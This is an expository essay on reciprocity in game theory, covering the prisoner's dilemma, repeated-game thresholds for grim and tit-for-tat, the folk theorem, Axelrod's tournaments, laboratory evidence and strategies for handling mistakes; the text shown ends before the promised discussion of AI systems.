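# Reciprocity among strategic agents: its basis in game theory, its use in politics, and its limits with AI systems

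## What reciprocity is and what it assumes about the other party

Reciprocity is treating others according to how they have acted, which means returning good for good, and withholding help or retaliating after harm. Suppose two neighbours, Mira and Jonas, each need a house. They agree to work together on Mira's house this summer and on Jonas's the next. By autumn Mira has her house, and nothing stops her from staying at home the next summer. If she helps Jonas because he helped her, she reciprocates. If she stays at home and Jonas refuses to lend her his cart that winter because of it, he reciprocates too.

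The bargain comes from the account of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, where it ends badly. Mira breaks her promise and then sees that Jonas, who has no house, has a reason to take hers. Guarding against him is difficult, so killing him first starts to look easier. Jonas can work this out too, which gives him a reason to attack before she does. This can start even if neither of them is wicked, because a suspicion that the other might cheat is enough. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler who punishes promise-breakers so severely that people are better off keeping their promises. Much of the interest in reciprocity comes from the possibility that it can partly enforce promises without a ruler, because each party can hold the other to the bargain by what he or she does next.

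### Altruism, the golden rule, deterrence and barter

An altruist helps regardless of what the other person has done or will do. Jonas's first summer of work is hard to classify because Mira has not yet done anything for him to return. An observer could tell whether the work was a gift or the opening move of a reciprocal arrangement only by seeing what he does after a breach. It was altruism if he would keep building for her after she stayed at home, and an offer of reciprocity if he would stop.

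The golden rule (treat others as you would wish them to treat you) also takes no account of what the others have done, so it can allow a wrong to go unanswered. While Mira and Jonas both keep their word, the rule and reciprocity recommend the same conduct. They can agree even after a breach. A man who sincerely wishes to be called to account when he cheats will, under the golden rule, call other cheats to account. But he decides this from his own wishes, whereas a reciprocator decides it from the other person's past conduct.

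Pure deterrence is harder to distinguish from reciprocity, because it also answers harm with harm. An army that shoots deserters makes running at least as dangerous as standing, and Hobbes's ruler likewise punishes people who break promises so that others will keep theirs. Unlike reciprocity, deterrence doesn't return good for good; a soldier who stays at his post gets nothing for it beyond not being shot. Deterrence also works through what people expect, regardless of what really happened. If a whole regiment wrongly believed that a man had deserted, shooting him would frighten the others as much as shooting a real deserter, but a reciprocator who knew the truth would have no reason to harm him. Most actual retaliation is probably a mixture of the two. Jonas may keep back his cart partly because of what Mira did and partly so that she turns up next time.

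In a simultaneous barter the goods change hands at the same moment, so neither side is responding to an earlier act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a case in which a similar trade fails. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and either cap rather than none. Each decides separately whether to keep the cap or hand it over. Bill is better off keeping his cap whatever Rose does, and Rose is better off keeping hers whatever Bill does, so both keep the cap they like less. Ordinary barter avoids this outcome only because something ties the two handovers together, such as a shop counter or a law against theft. If Rose has to give first and Bill then decides, the trade depends on reciprocity again.

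### The prisoner's dilemma

The caps form a prisoner's dilemma: a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. ("Game" here covers any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others choose.) The name goes back to a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners his freedom for testifying against a silent accomplice. Staying silent is cooperating and confessing is defecting. Game theorists write the four payoffs as T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. The dilemma requires that T > R > P > S. With the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with Row's payoff first in each cell, the table is:

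| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 (R, R) | 0, 5 (S, T) |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection is better for Row in both cases, so it *dominates* cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 or 2 points and raises the other's by 3 or 4, so both gain if both cooperate, but neither has a reason to cooperate unilaterally.

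Kindness does not necessarily remove the problem. The payoffs stand for whatever the players care about, so two charities with different causes can face the same payoff table as two thieves.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it can be bad for everyone in it. This seems to have interested Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND Corporation mathematicians who are usually credited with discovering the game. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession, and neither defected every time. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report,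 pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. He also distinguished games of a fixed length from games in which another round is always possible.

In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation repeatedly, and each can base their next move on what the other did before. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance of another round. It is also the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff, and Nash noticed that a fixed chance of ending is equivalent to a fixed discount rate. Two simple strategies for reciprocating are tit-for-tat and grim. Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Grim means cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever. Nash saw that two grim players can be in equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, though δ must be high enough.

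For repeated play, theorists often also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here that average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose Jonas threatens to burn down Mira's barn, and his own beside it, if she cheats. She may doubt that he would do it after she had cheated, since the fire would only add to his losses. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat would still be worth carrying out if the time came. The grim strategy meets this condition when both players use it, because once both are defecting for good, neither gains by cooperating alone.

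Reciprocity of any kind can also be direct or indirect, specific or diffuse, and instrumental or intrinsic. Direct reciprocity is a response to how the other party has treated oneself, as when Mira works for Jonas because he worked for her. Indirect reciprocity is a response to how the other party has treated third parties, as when a villager declines to work for Mira after hearing that she broke her word. Specific reciprocity is the exchange of equivalent benefits between named partners, such as a summer's work for a summer's work. Diffuse reciprocity means meeting general standards of conduct toward a group without demanding equivalence in each exchange. The political scientist Robert Keohane drew this contrast between specific and diffuse reciprocity for relations between states. Reciprocity is instrumental when people reciprocate for future gain, and intrinsic when they reciprocate even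 though no gain can follow, as Mira would if she finished Jonas's roof the day before leaving the village for good.

### Fixed surroundings and strategic agents

In the single round, Row needed to know only her own payoffs and didn't have to consider how Column thinks. When the game is repeated, the other party's thinking matters. Jonas's keeping back his cart influences Mira only if she notices, connects it with what she did, and expects more of the same. Using reciprocity to influence someone therefore assumes that they are a strategic agent, one who chooses based on what others will do and expects others to do the same.

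In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster distinguishes parametric from strategic choice. In parametric choice, a person treats everything around her as fixed, including other people, and looks for the best response. In strategic choice, she takes into account that others are choosing too, partly based on what they expect her to do. Elster treats strategic behaviour as a uniquely human capacity. In *Strategic interaction*, Elster (2015) suggests that game theory would be better named "the theory of interdependent decisions", which describes the subject more exactly.

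A river-crossing example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a choice changes when another person is trying to predict it. A traveller can cross by a safe bridge, one with a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, or one with a 20% risk from cobras. The rocks and cobras do not respond to her plans, so she takes the safe bridge. Now suppose a pursuer with a gun waits on the far bank and will kill her if she picks the bridge he is watching. The safe bridge becomes a bad choice because it is the obvious one, unless he expects her to avoid it for that reason, in which case it may be a good one, and this reasoning can continue without end. She can avoid the regress by choosing at random. If the pursuer cares only that she dies, her best strategy is to take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, which gives her roughly a 60% chance of living whichever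 bridge he watches.

The fugitive gains from being hard to predict, while a reciprocator usually wants to be predictable, because a response can't influence what others do beforehand unless they expect it. But both attribute the same abilities to the other party.

The other party must have aims, or there is nothing to give or withhold. It must have foresight, or next year's loss will carry no weight this year. Elster has a useful notion here, which he calls waiting: passing up a gain now for the sake of a larger one later. Natural selection cannot do it, on his account, because it never turns down a favourable mutation in the hope of a better one. A player who gives up a 5 today for a run of 3s is waiting in much the same sense. (Elster does allow that organisms which evolve in response to each other form a "quasi-strategic" environment, so a pattern of give and take need not prove that anyone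 planned it.)

A strategic agent can also respond to what others do, including by acting early to avoid a harm it expects. It can bargain, offering one act in return for another, and it can conceal its preferences. *Nested Games and Rationality*, which opens the political scientist George Tsebelis's *Nested Games*, describes a case from a Finnish presidential election. The Communists wanted Kekkonen to win, and he could beat Fagerholm in the last round but could not beat Paasikivi. So they misrepresented their preferences in an earlier round to eliminate Paasikivi. Anyone who took those votes as sincere would have misjudged what the Communists wanted. A reciprocator has the same difficulty, since the other party may have staged the conduct he is responding to for him to see.

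Treating people parametrically, as if their behavior were fixed, is often sensible. In a perfectly competitive market, each producer is too small to affect the others, so a wheat farmer can take the price as given and ignore other farmers' plans. But he also has nobody in particular to reward or punish, so reciprocity has no role.

### The participant and the objective attitude

Elster's contrast is about how to choose well. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) drew one about how people regard each other. Someone who takes the *participant* attitude is involved with the other person and open to gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings. These are reactions to the attitude an act shows as much as to its effects. If a man treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the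 contempt in a way that I would not resent the accident. Someone who takes the *objective* attitude sees the other person as a subject for policy or treatment, to be managed, cured or trained.

Strawson distinguishes two kinds of reason for not resenting someone who has harmed us. "He didn't know" and "they left him no alternative" are reasons not to resent this act, though the man remains someone we can properly resent. "He's only a child" is a reason to see the person himself differently. A reciprocator likewise needs to ask whether the act was really a defection and whether it makes sense to answer this agent in kind. Strawson also describes indignation, which is resentment felt on behalf of somebody else and looks like the emotional side of indirect reciprocity.

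The distinction between strategic agents and everything else does not match Strawson's distinction between people we treat as participants and those we treat as objects to manage. Strawson says that one can fight, and even negotiate with, a person toward whom one's attitude is wholly objective, though one cannot quarrel or reason with him. Fighting and negotiating are highly strategic, so we can treat someone as a strategic agent without treating him as a participant.

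Treating another party as a strategic agent does not amount to respecting or trusting them. In the familiar story, Cortez burned his ships where the Aztecs could see, because he expected them to reason that only a very confident commander would destroy his own means of retreat. He credited them with intelligence in order to conquer them. Hobbes's neighbours fear each other because each knows that the other can think ahead, and in one way they would be safer if one of them could not.

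Kindness does not require the strategic stance. Strawson allows that the objective attitude may include pity and even some kinds of love. A nurse who looks after a man with advanced dementia may manage him for his own sake, hiding the front-door key and keeping the lights low in the evening. She does not expect him to bargain, and she would think it absurd to withhold his supper because he shouted at her.

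Strawson thought that people can also view normal adults objectively, as an aid to policy or a refuge from the strains of involvement, but cannot do so for long. He offers this as a commonplace rather than a finding, though it is hard to dispute. If he is right, the two motives for reciprocating require different assumptions about the other party. Instrumental reciprocity assumes only that the other party, even an enemy, can foresee a response and adjust to it. Reciprocity out of gratitude or resentment rests on the much stronger assumption that the other party's good or ill will matters to us.

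That leaves open when reciprocity is rational, given that in a single round of the dilemma a player always does better by defecting. It also leaves open how quickly and how hard to respond, when to forgive, and what to do about an opponent who has worked out a player's rule and means to exploit it. Finally, it leaves open which parties reciprocity applies to. Mira and Jonas can each build a house and each withhold a cart. Some parties can do neither, which the philosophers Lawrence Becker and John Rawls treated as a problem of justice, and others may be so much more capable than we are that nothing we could withhold would matter to them.

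## How repeated play can make reciprocity rational

When another round may follow, Column can make Row's later payoffs depend on what Row does now. Row then has to weigh the gain from defecting today against the later loss from Column's response. For two grim players, we can work out how high δ must be for cooperation to be rational from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 alone.

### Permanent retaliation

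Suppose Column plays grim. If Row cooperates throughout, he gets 3 in this round, 3 in the next with weight δ, 3 in the one after with weight δ², and so on. The weights 1 + δ + δ² + … add up to 1/(1 − δ), so this stream is worth 3/(1 − δ). If he defects, he gets 5 now. Column then defects in every later round, and the best he can do is defect too, for 1 per round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

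3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. With letters in place of the numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

By defecting, Row gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. When δ is 1/2, there is one later round on average, so the expected loss equals the gain. Row has no reason to wait and defect later, since he would face the same comparison then.

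Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, that grim is the harshest response to a defection. So if δ is below 1/2, no strategy can keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round.

### Tit-for-tat needs more patience

Tit-for-tat is milder. If Row defects and then cooperates once while Column retaliates, she goes back to cooperating. This gives him two ways of exploiting her. He can defect forever, which pays exactly what it pays against grim, so a δ of 1/2 is enough to deter it. Or he can alternate, defecting in one round and accepting the retaliation in the next. Over two rounds, alternating gives him 5 and then 0, while cooperating gives him 3 and then 3. Cooperating is at least as good when

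3 + 3δ ≥ 5 + 0δ,

so δ must be at least 2/3. In letters, R + δR ≥ T + δS, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

The same two rounds then repeat, so comparing one pair of rounds is enough for the whole game. Row has no other deviations to consider, because Column's next move depends only on his last move. At any point she is about to cooperate or defect, and he only has to decide what to do in each case.

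With δ at 0.6, then, grim can sustain cooperation and tit-for-tat can't. The milder response requires a longer future.

When δ is above 2/3, two players who both use tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium is generally not subgame-perfect, because a player would rather not carry out the threat that sustains it. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose that Row defects once. Tit-for-tat requires Column to defect in the next round, while Row, copying her earlier move, cooperates. They then swap roles every round, forever. From her retaliation on, Column gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth about 26. If she cooperated instead, Row would too, and she would get 3 in every round, which is worth 30. Column therefore has the same reason not to retaliate that Row had not to defect first. But if Row expects her not to retaliate, nothing deters him from defecting. Grim avoids this problem because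 its threat is credible.

### The folk theorem

Constant cooperation is only one of many outcomes that threats can sustain. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. A player's *minimax* payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can hold the player to when he or she responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row can then secure 1 by defecting too. According to the folk theorem, if the game can produce a pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than his or her minimax payoff, then some equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair, provided that the players are patient enough.

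The proof generalizes the argument for grim. Both players follow a sequence of moves that gives the desired average payoffs. If one departs from it, the other holds that player to the minimax payoff from then on. The player who departs gains a limited amount once but loses something in every later round, so the losses exceed the gain when δ is close enough to 1.

This shows that there is a Nash equilibrium, but punishing someone forever may also hurt the punisher, as burning both barns would have hurt Jonas. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe a simple fix that the economist James Friedman published in 1971. After any departure, the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the single round. No player can gain by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, so the threat is credible. But Friedman's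 method covers only outcomes that everyone prefers to the single-round equilibrium. This doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where the single-round equilibrium and the minimax both give 1. In other games the minimax can be lower than the equilibrium payoff.

Fudenberg and Maskin therefore use temporary punishments. In a two-player game, if either player departs from the agreed sequence, both minimax each other for a set number of rounds and then return to it. A player who fails to carry out the punishment is punished in turn. The punishment must be long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating, but short enough that both players would rather complete it and return to the agreed sequence. With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to punish one another at once, and the theorem then needs a further condition that allows the players to reward those who did the punishing.

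Repetition therefore permits reciprocity but does not require it. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however high δ is, since a player who expects the other to defect in every round gains nothing by cooperating. Very unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose that in every second round Column defects while Row cooperates, and that in the other rounds both cooperate. Column averages 4 and Row averages 1.5. If Row ever refuses to be exploited, both defect from then on, which is the same threat that would enforce a fair bargain between them. Row would then get 1 per round, so with δ at 0.9 he does better by accepting the unequal arrangement.

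### What selects among the equilibria

If so many outcomes are possible, something other than the equilibrium condition must determine which one occurs. The sucker's payoff, S, doesn't appear in the threshold for grim, because the calculation assumes that Row knows Column is playing grim. A player who isn't sure of this will also worry about receiving S if she is the only one to cooperate.

Dal Bó and Fréchette handle this by reducing the game to a choice between grim and permanent defection. Take δ = 0.75. If the other player uses grim, then grim earns 12 and permanent defection earns 8. If the other player always defects, grim earns 3 and permanent defection earns 4. Choosing grim therefore gains 4 in one case and loses 1 in the other, so it pays if there is at least a one-in-five chance that the other player has chosen grim too. The same calculation for other values of δ gives:

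| δ | Lowest chance of meeting grim at which grim pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Theorists call cooperation *risk-dominant* when the required chance is 50% or less, meaning that it is the better bet for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With these payoffs, that happens once δ reaches 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but only someone fairly confident that the other player will cooperate would try it. Past experience can build or destroy that confidence, so groups with identical payoffs may settle into very different habits.

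### When everyone knows which round is the last

All of this assumes that another round is always possible. Suppose instead that the players know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, they have no future play to influence, so both defect, as they would in a single round. In the ninth, they know that both will defect in the tenth whatever happens, so neither gains by cooperating and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Theorists call this *backward induction*. The argument also applies to a thousand rounds, but the two colleagues who played a hundred rounds for Flood and Dresher did not defect in every round, and most subjects in later experiments haven't either.

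Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a slight doubt about the other player can restore cooperation. Suppose Column thinks there is a small chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, when in fact he is an ordinary self-interested player. If he ever defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, she learns that he is an ordinary player, and by backward induction both defect until the end. So Row has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, since revealing himself would gain him one good round but lose him the benefits of cooperation in the later ones. Column has a reason to cooperate as well. She risks one bad round if Row is an ordinary player, but if he can only play tit-for-tat, she can have mutual cooperation for the rest of the game. With enough rounds left, even a small chance of that is worth the risk.

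Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, their formula implies that Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain, which is 62 rounds if q is one in ten and 602 if it is one in a hundred. Kreps and colleagues note that defection may begin much later than these limits imply.

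In another version of the model, Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, but he isn't sure she knows that he knows. He acts as if he were unsure about her, hoping to deceive her, and she pretends to be deceived because this benefits her too. Kreps and colleagues also let each player suspect that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. This can also support long cooperation, but only if both players have this suspicion, and even then permanent defection is possible.

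Fudenberg and Maskin found a weakness in this kind of explanation. If players slightly suspect each other of some other odd behaviour, the same method can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows. The model therefore explains cooperation only if players are more likely to suspect tit-for-tat than the alternatives. That seems plausible for people, who learn the rule in childhood, but it's an assumption about psychology that doesn't follow from the mathematics. Andreoni and Miller provide some evidence for it in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, where they tested the model in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

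### Axelrod's tournaments

To study how best to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play it with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 (Axelrod, 1984, *The Evolution of Cooperation*). He received 14 entries from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself, and against a program that chose at random. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with the highest average score.

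Axelrod then circulated the results and held a second tournament. It drew 62 entries from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and several were attempts to improve on tit-for-tat. The entrants did not know how long the games would last. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes δ about 0.997, far above both thresholds. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

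Tit-for-tat can at best draw an individual match, because it never defects more often than its opponent. It won overall by collecting many high-scoring draws, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other. Axelrod attributed its success to four qualities. It was *nice*, meaning never the first to defect, so it avoided unnecessary conflict. It was *retaliatory*, which discouraged opponents from persisting in defection. It was *forgiving*, so cooperation could resume after a defection. And it was *clear*, so opponents could recognize its strategy and see that cooperation was their best reply.

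These lessons became very popular, but game theorists objected to them almost from the start. No strategy is best against every opponent. For example, the best reply to a player who always cooperates is to defect every time, but tit-for-tat always cooperates with such a player. A tournament therefore measures how well a program does against the particular programs people submitted.

The economist Ken Binmore pressed this point in a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*. After the second tournament, Axelrod had simulated a kind of evolution in which high-scoring programs became more numerous in each generation. Tit-for-tat ended up most common, but Binmore notes that it made up only a little over a sixth of the final population. The result also depended on how common each program was at the start. Tit-for-tat came out most numerous in five of the six starting mixtures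 Axelrod tried, but in only about a quarter of cases when another researcher, Linster, systematically explored all possible mixtures. Linster also replaced the entries with the 26 simplest strategies, those that need at most two internal states. From many starting points, grim, which never forgives a defection, then grew to more than half of the population.

Binmore also disputes niceness. He cites long simulations by Probst in which tit-for-tat and similar strategies did well at first but then lost out to "mean" strategies, which begin by defecting. A simple example is tat-for-tit, which defects until the opponent defects too, then cooperates until the opponent's next defection. Two players using it defect once and cooperate from then on, but either would exploit an unconditional cooperator indefinitely. Axelrod had argued that mean strategies would die out once they had eliminated their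 victims. That is true of permanent defectors, who do badly against each other, but not of tat-for-tit players, who cooperate with each other. Of the four qualities, Binmore accepts only retaliation, and only for two-player games. He credits Axelrod with making game theorists take evolution seriously as a way of selecting among the equilibria of the folk theorem, but points out that cooperation was already known to be a possible equilibrium decades earlier.

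Axelrod fixed the lengths of the second tournament's games in advance, so he was simulating a finite game. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) argued that cooperation survived in the simulation only because the set of available strategies was so restricted. In Nachbar's own simulations, cooperation could flourish for a long time, but exploitation eventually eliminated it. I think this does little practical damage to Axelrod's result, because, as Binmore acknowledges, none of the submitted programs was written to exploit the ending, and Linster got similar results with an infinite game.

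In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code for the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate version of it by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won about 31%, so Axelrod's tournament might have had a different winner with other random numbers. The programs also cooperated unusually often, 75% of the time, probably because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to work well with tit-for-tat.

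Knight and colleagues then added up to four newer strategies to the field, in every possible combination, and tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. But in a field of 272 strategies, the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, finished 16th, behind 15 newcomers. Most of the leaders had been trained by machine rather than written by hand. Tit-for-tat also lost its lead in the original field when a random 1% of moves were switched between cooperation and defection.

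Knight and colleagues found that the new leading strategies fit a different set of lessons, from Glynatsi, Knight and Harper's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020). A player should be a little envious, be nice when games are long or free of errors, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and adjust to how cooperative the others are, and it may be clever. The earlier lessons also recommended reciprocity, but they favored simplicity and unconditional niceness.

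### What people do

Tournaments show which programs score well, but people may play quite differently. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 experiments in which 2,415 subjects made 157,170 choices, with a random rule deciding after each round whether the game went on. (One or both of them had co-written the studies that supplied most of the subjects, but they report that the main results hold without those studies.)

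A longer expected future increases cooperation, and the effect grows with experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% when subjects play their first repeated game. By their fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20% to 81%. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s probably found such weak effects because each subject played only one game per condition. Cooperation also depends on the possibility of another round, not just the number of rounds. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games with a random ending to games of fixed length. The survey reports that subjects cooperated significantly more when the ending was random, even though the expected length was the same.

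The equilibrium condition is useful mainly for predicting when cooperation will fail. By the seventh game, only 14% of subjects opened with cooperation when it could not be an equilibrium, against 49% when it could. Even when cooperation was also risk-dominant, only 56% opened with it. The sucker's payoff has a large effect, as the reasoning about uncertainty suggests. Two experiments set δ at 0.875. On a scale where R is 3 and P is 1, the first had T at about 3.7 and S at about 0.3, and 86% of subjects opened with cooperation. The second had T at 4 and S at −6, and only about a third did. Grim could easily sustain cooperation in both.

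Subjects also learned from earlier games. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game with cooperation if their partner in the previous game, usually a different person, had done so. They were also about 6 points more likely to open with cooperation if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds rather than 5.

Most of this cooperation seems to be calculated. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens that the survey describes, subjects could choose one move if the round was the last and another if it wasn't. They defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they learned that the other player had. Generosity in a one-off money-dividing game did not predict cooperation in repeated games where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

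Dal Bó and Fréchette found that permanent defection, grim and tit-for-tat accounted for most behaviour in 15 of 17 experimental conditions, in a mix that depended on the payoffs. In one study that asked subjects to specify their strategies, with δ at 0.75 and a small temptation to defect, 35% chose grim, 30% tit-for-tat and 12% permanent defection. With a large temptation and a worse sucker's payoff, permanent defection rose to 47%, while grim and tit-for-tat fell to 10% each. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. Many people relied on tit-for-tat even though a rational player would not want to carry out its threat. In these games each player saw exactly what the other had chosen, so nobody retaliated against a defection that had never happened.

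## Mistakes, retaliation and forgiveness

People sometimes defect by accident. Mira may set out to work on Jonas's roof and lose a wheel on the way, but Jonas sees only that she didn't come. Game theorists call such random errors *noise*, and tit-for-tat performs badly when they occur. In the table below, both players use tit-for-tat, and Row defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | Row | Column | Payoffs (Row, Column) |
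|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

After a mistaken defection, the players take turns defecting, as they would after a deliberate one, until one of them makes another mistake. Meanwhile, they average 2.5 points each per round instead of 3.

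The second mistake may not help. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. But if the other player defects by accident, both are now defecting, and they continue until a third mistake sends them back to alternating. When errors are rare, then, a mistake always turns mutual cooperation or mutual defection into alternation, and turns alternation into one or the other with equal probability. Over a very long game the pair spends a quarter of the time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is

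¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25,

which is what they would get by tossing coins. Making errors rarer does not raise this figure, because the players then take longer to leave cooperation but also longer to return to it. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, accordingly found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. In a short game the damage is smaller. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

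### Generous tit-for-tat

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability, g, after the other player defects. A higher g ends cycles of retaliation sooner but makes defection more attractive.

Suppose Column uses this strategy in a game with no foreseeable end, so that δ is practically 1. If Row always defects, Column cooperates in a fraction g of the rounds, and Row averages 5g + 1(1 − g), or 1 + 4g. As long as g is at most 1/2, this is no better than the 3 Row gets by cooperating. In general, the upper limit on g is (R − P)/(T − P).

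Row can also alternate. When he defects he gets 5, because Column is responding to his earlier cooperation. When he cooperates she is responding to his defection, so he gets 3 with probability g and otherwise 0. Two rounds of this are worth 5 + 3g, against 6 for cooperating twice, so g can be at most 1/3. In letters, the limit is 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Since g has to satisfy both conditions, the highest safe rate is

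min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

The first term guards against a player who defects occasionally and accepts the retaliation, and the second guards against one who always defects. Here the occasional defector is the greater danger. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2.5 instead of 1, the constant defector would be the greater danger, because he would lose little by giving up mutual cooperation.

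More elaborate strategies cannot beat these two. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) proved in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that one of three simple strategies is always a best reply to someone who reacts only to the last move: constant cooperation, constant defection or alternation. They credit the generous strategy to Molander and to a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund.

When g is 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If 1% of moves are mistakes, two such players average about 2.97 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

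Molander concluded that a player can be generous without risking exploitation, which is right in the sense that Row gains nothing by defecting. But when g is exactly 1/3, Row also loses nothing by alternating between cooperating and defecting, while Column's average falls from 3 to about 2.17. An opponent who wanted to hurt Column could do so without lowering his own average, which is a reason to forgive a little less often than the formula's maximum.

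### Contrition and win-stay lose-shift

Contrition makes the player who made a mistake responsible for restoring cooperation. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a contrite version of tit-for-tat in 1986, and *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes how it works. Each player has a good or a bad standing. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing who defects against one in bad standing keeps his good standing. A player using contrite tit-for-tat defects only when he is in good standing and the other player isn't.

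If Row defects by mistake, Column retaliates once. Row cooperates during the retaliation and does not answer it, and then both cooperate again.

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, does not use standing. A player repeats his last move if it earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0, so he cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. If Row defects by accident, he earns 5 and defects again, while Column earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation.

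All of this concerns errors of *execution*, in which a player does something he didn't intend and both players see what he did. In an error of *perception*, a player does what he intended but the other player sees something else, as when one government mistakes another's military exercise for preparations to attack. Contrition doesn't correct errors of this kind. Suppose Row cooperates but Column believes he defected. She retaliates, believing she is justified, and Row then retaliates against what he sees as an unprovoked defection. Each thinks the other ought to be contrite, so they take turns defecting, just as two tit-for-tat players would.

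| Both players use | Row defects by mistake | Column misreads Row's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | alternating retaliation | alternating retaliation |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | two retaliations on average | two retaliations on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | one retaliation | alternating retaliation |
| Win-stay lose-shift | one round of mutual defection | Column defects once, then one round of mutual defection |

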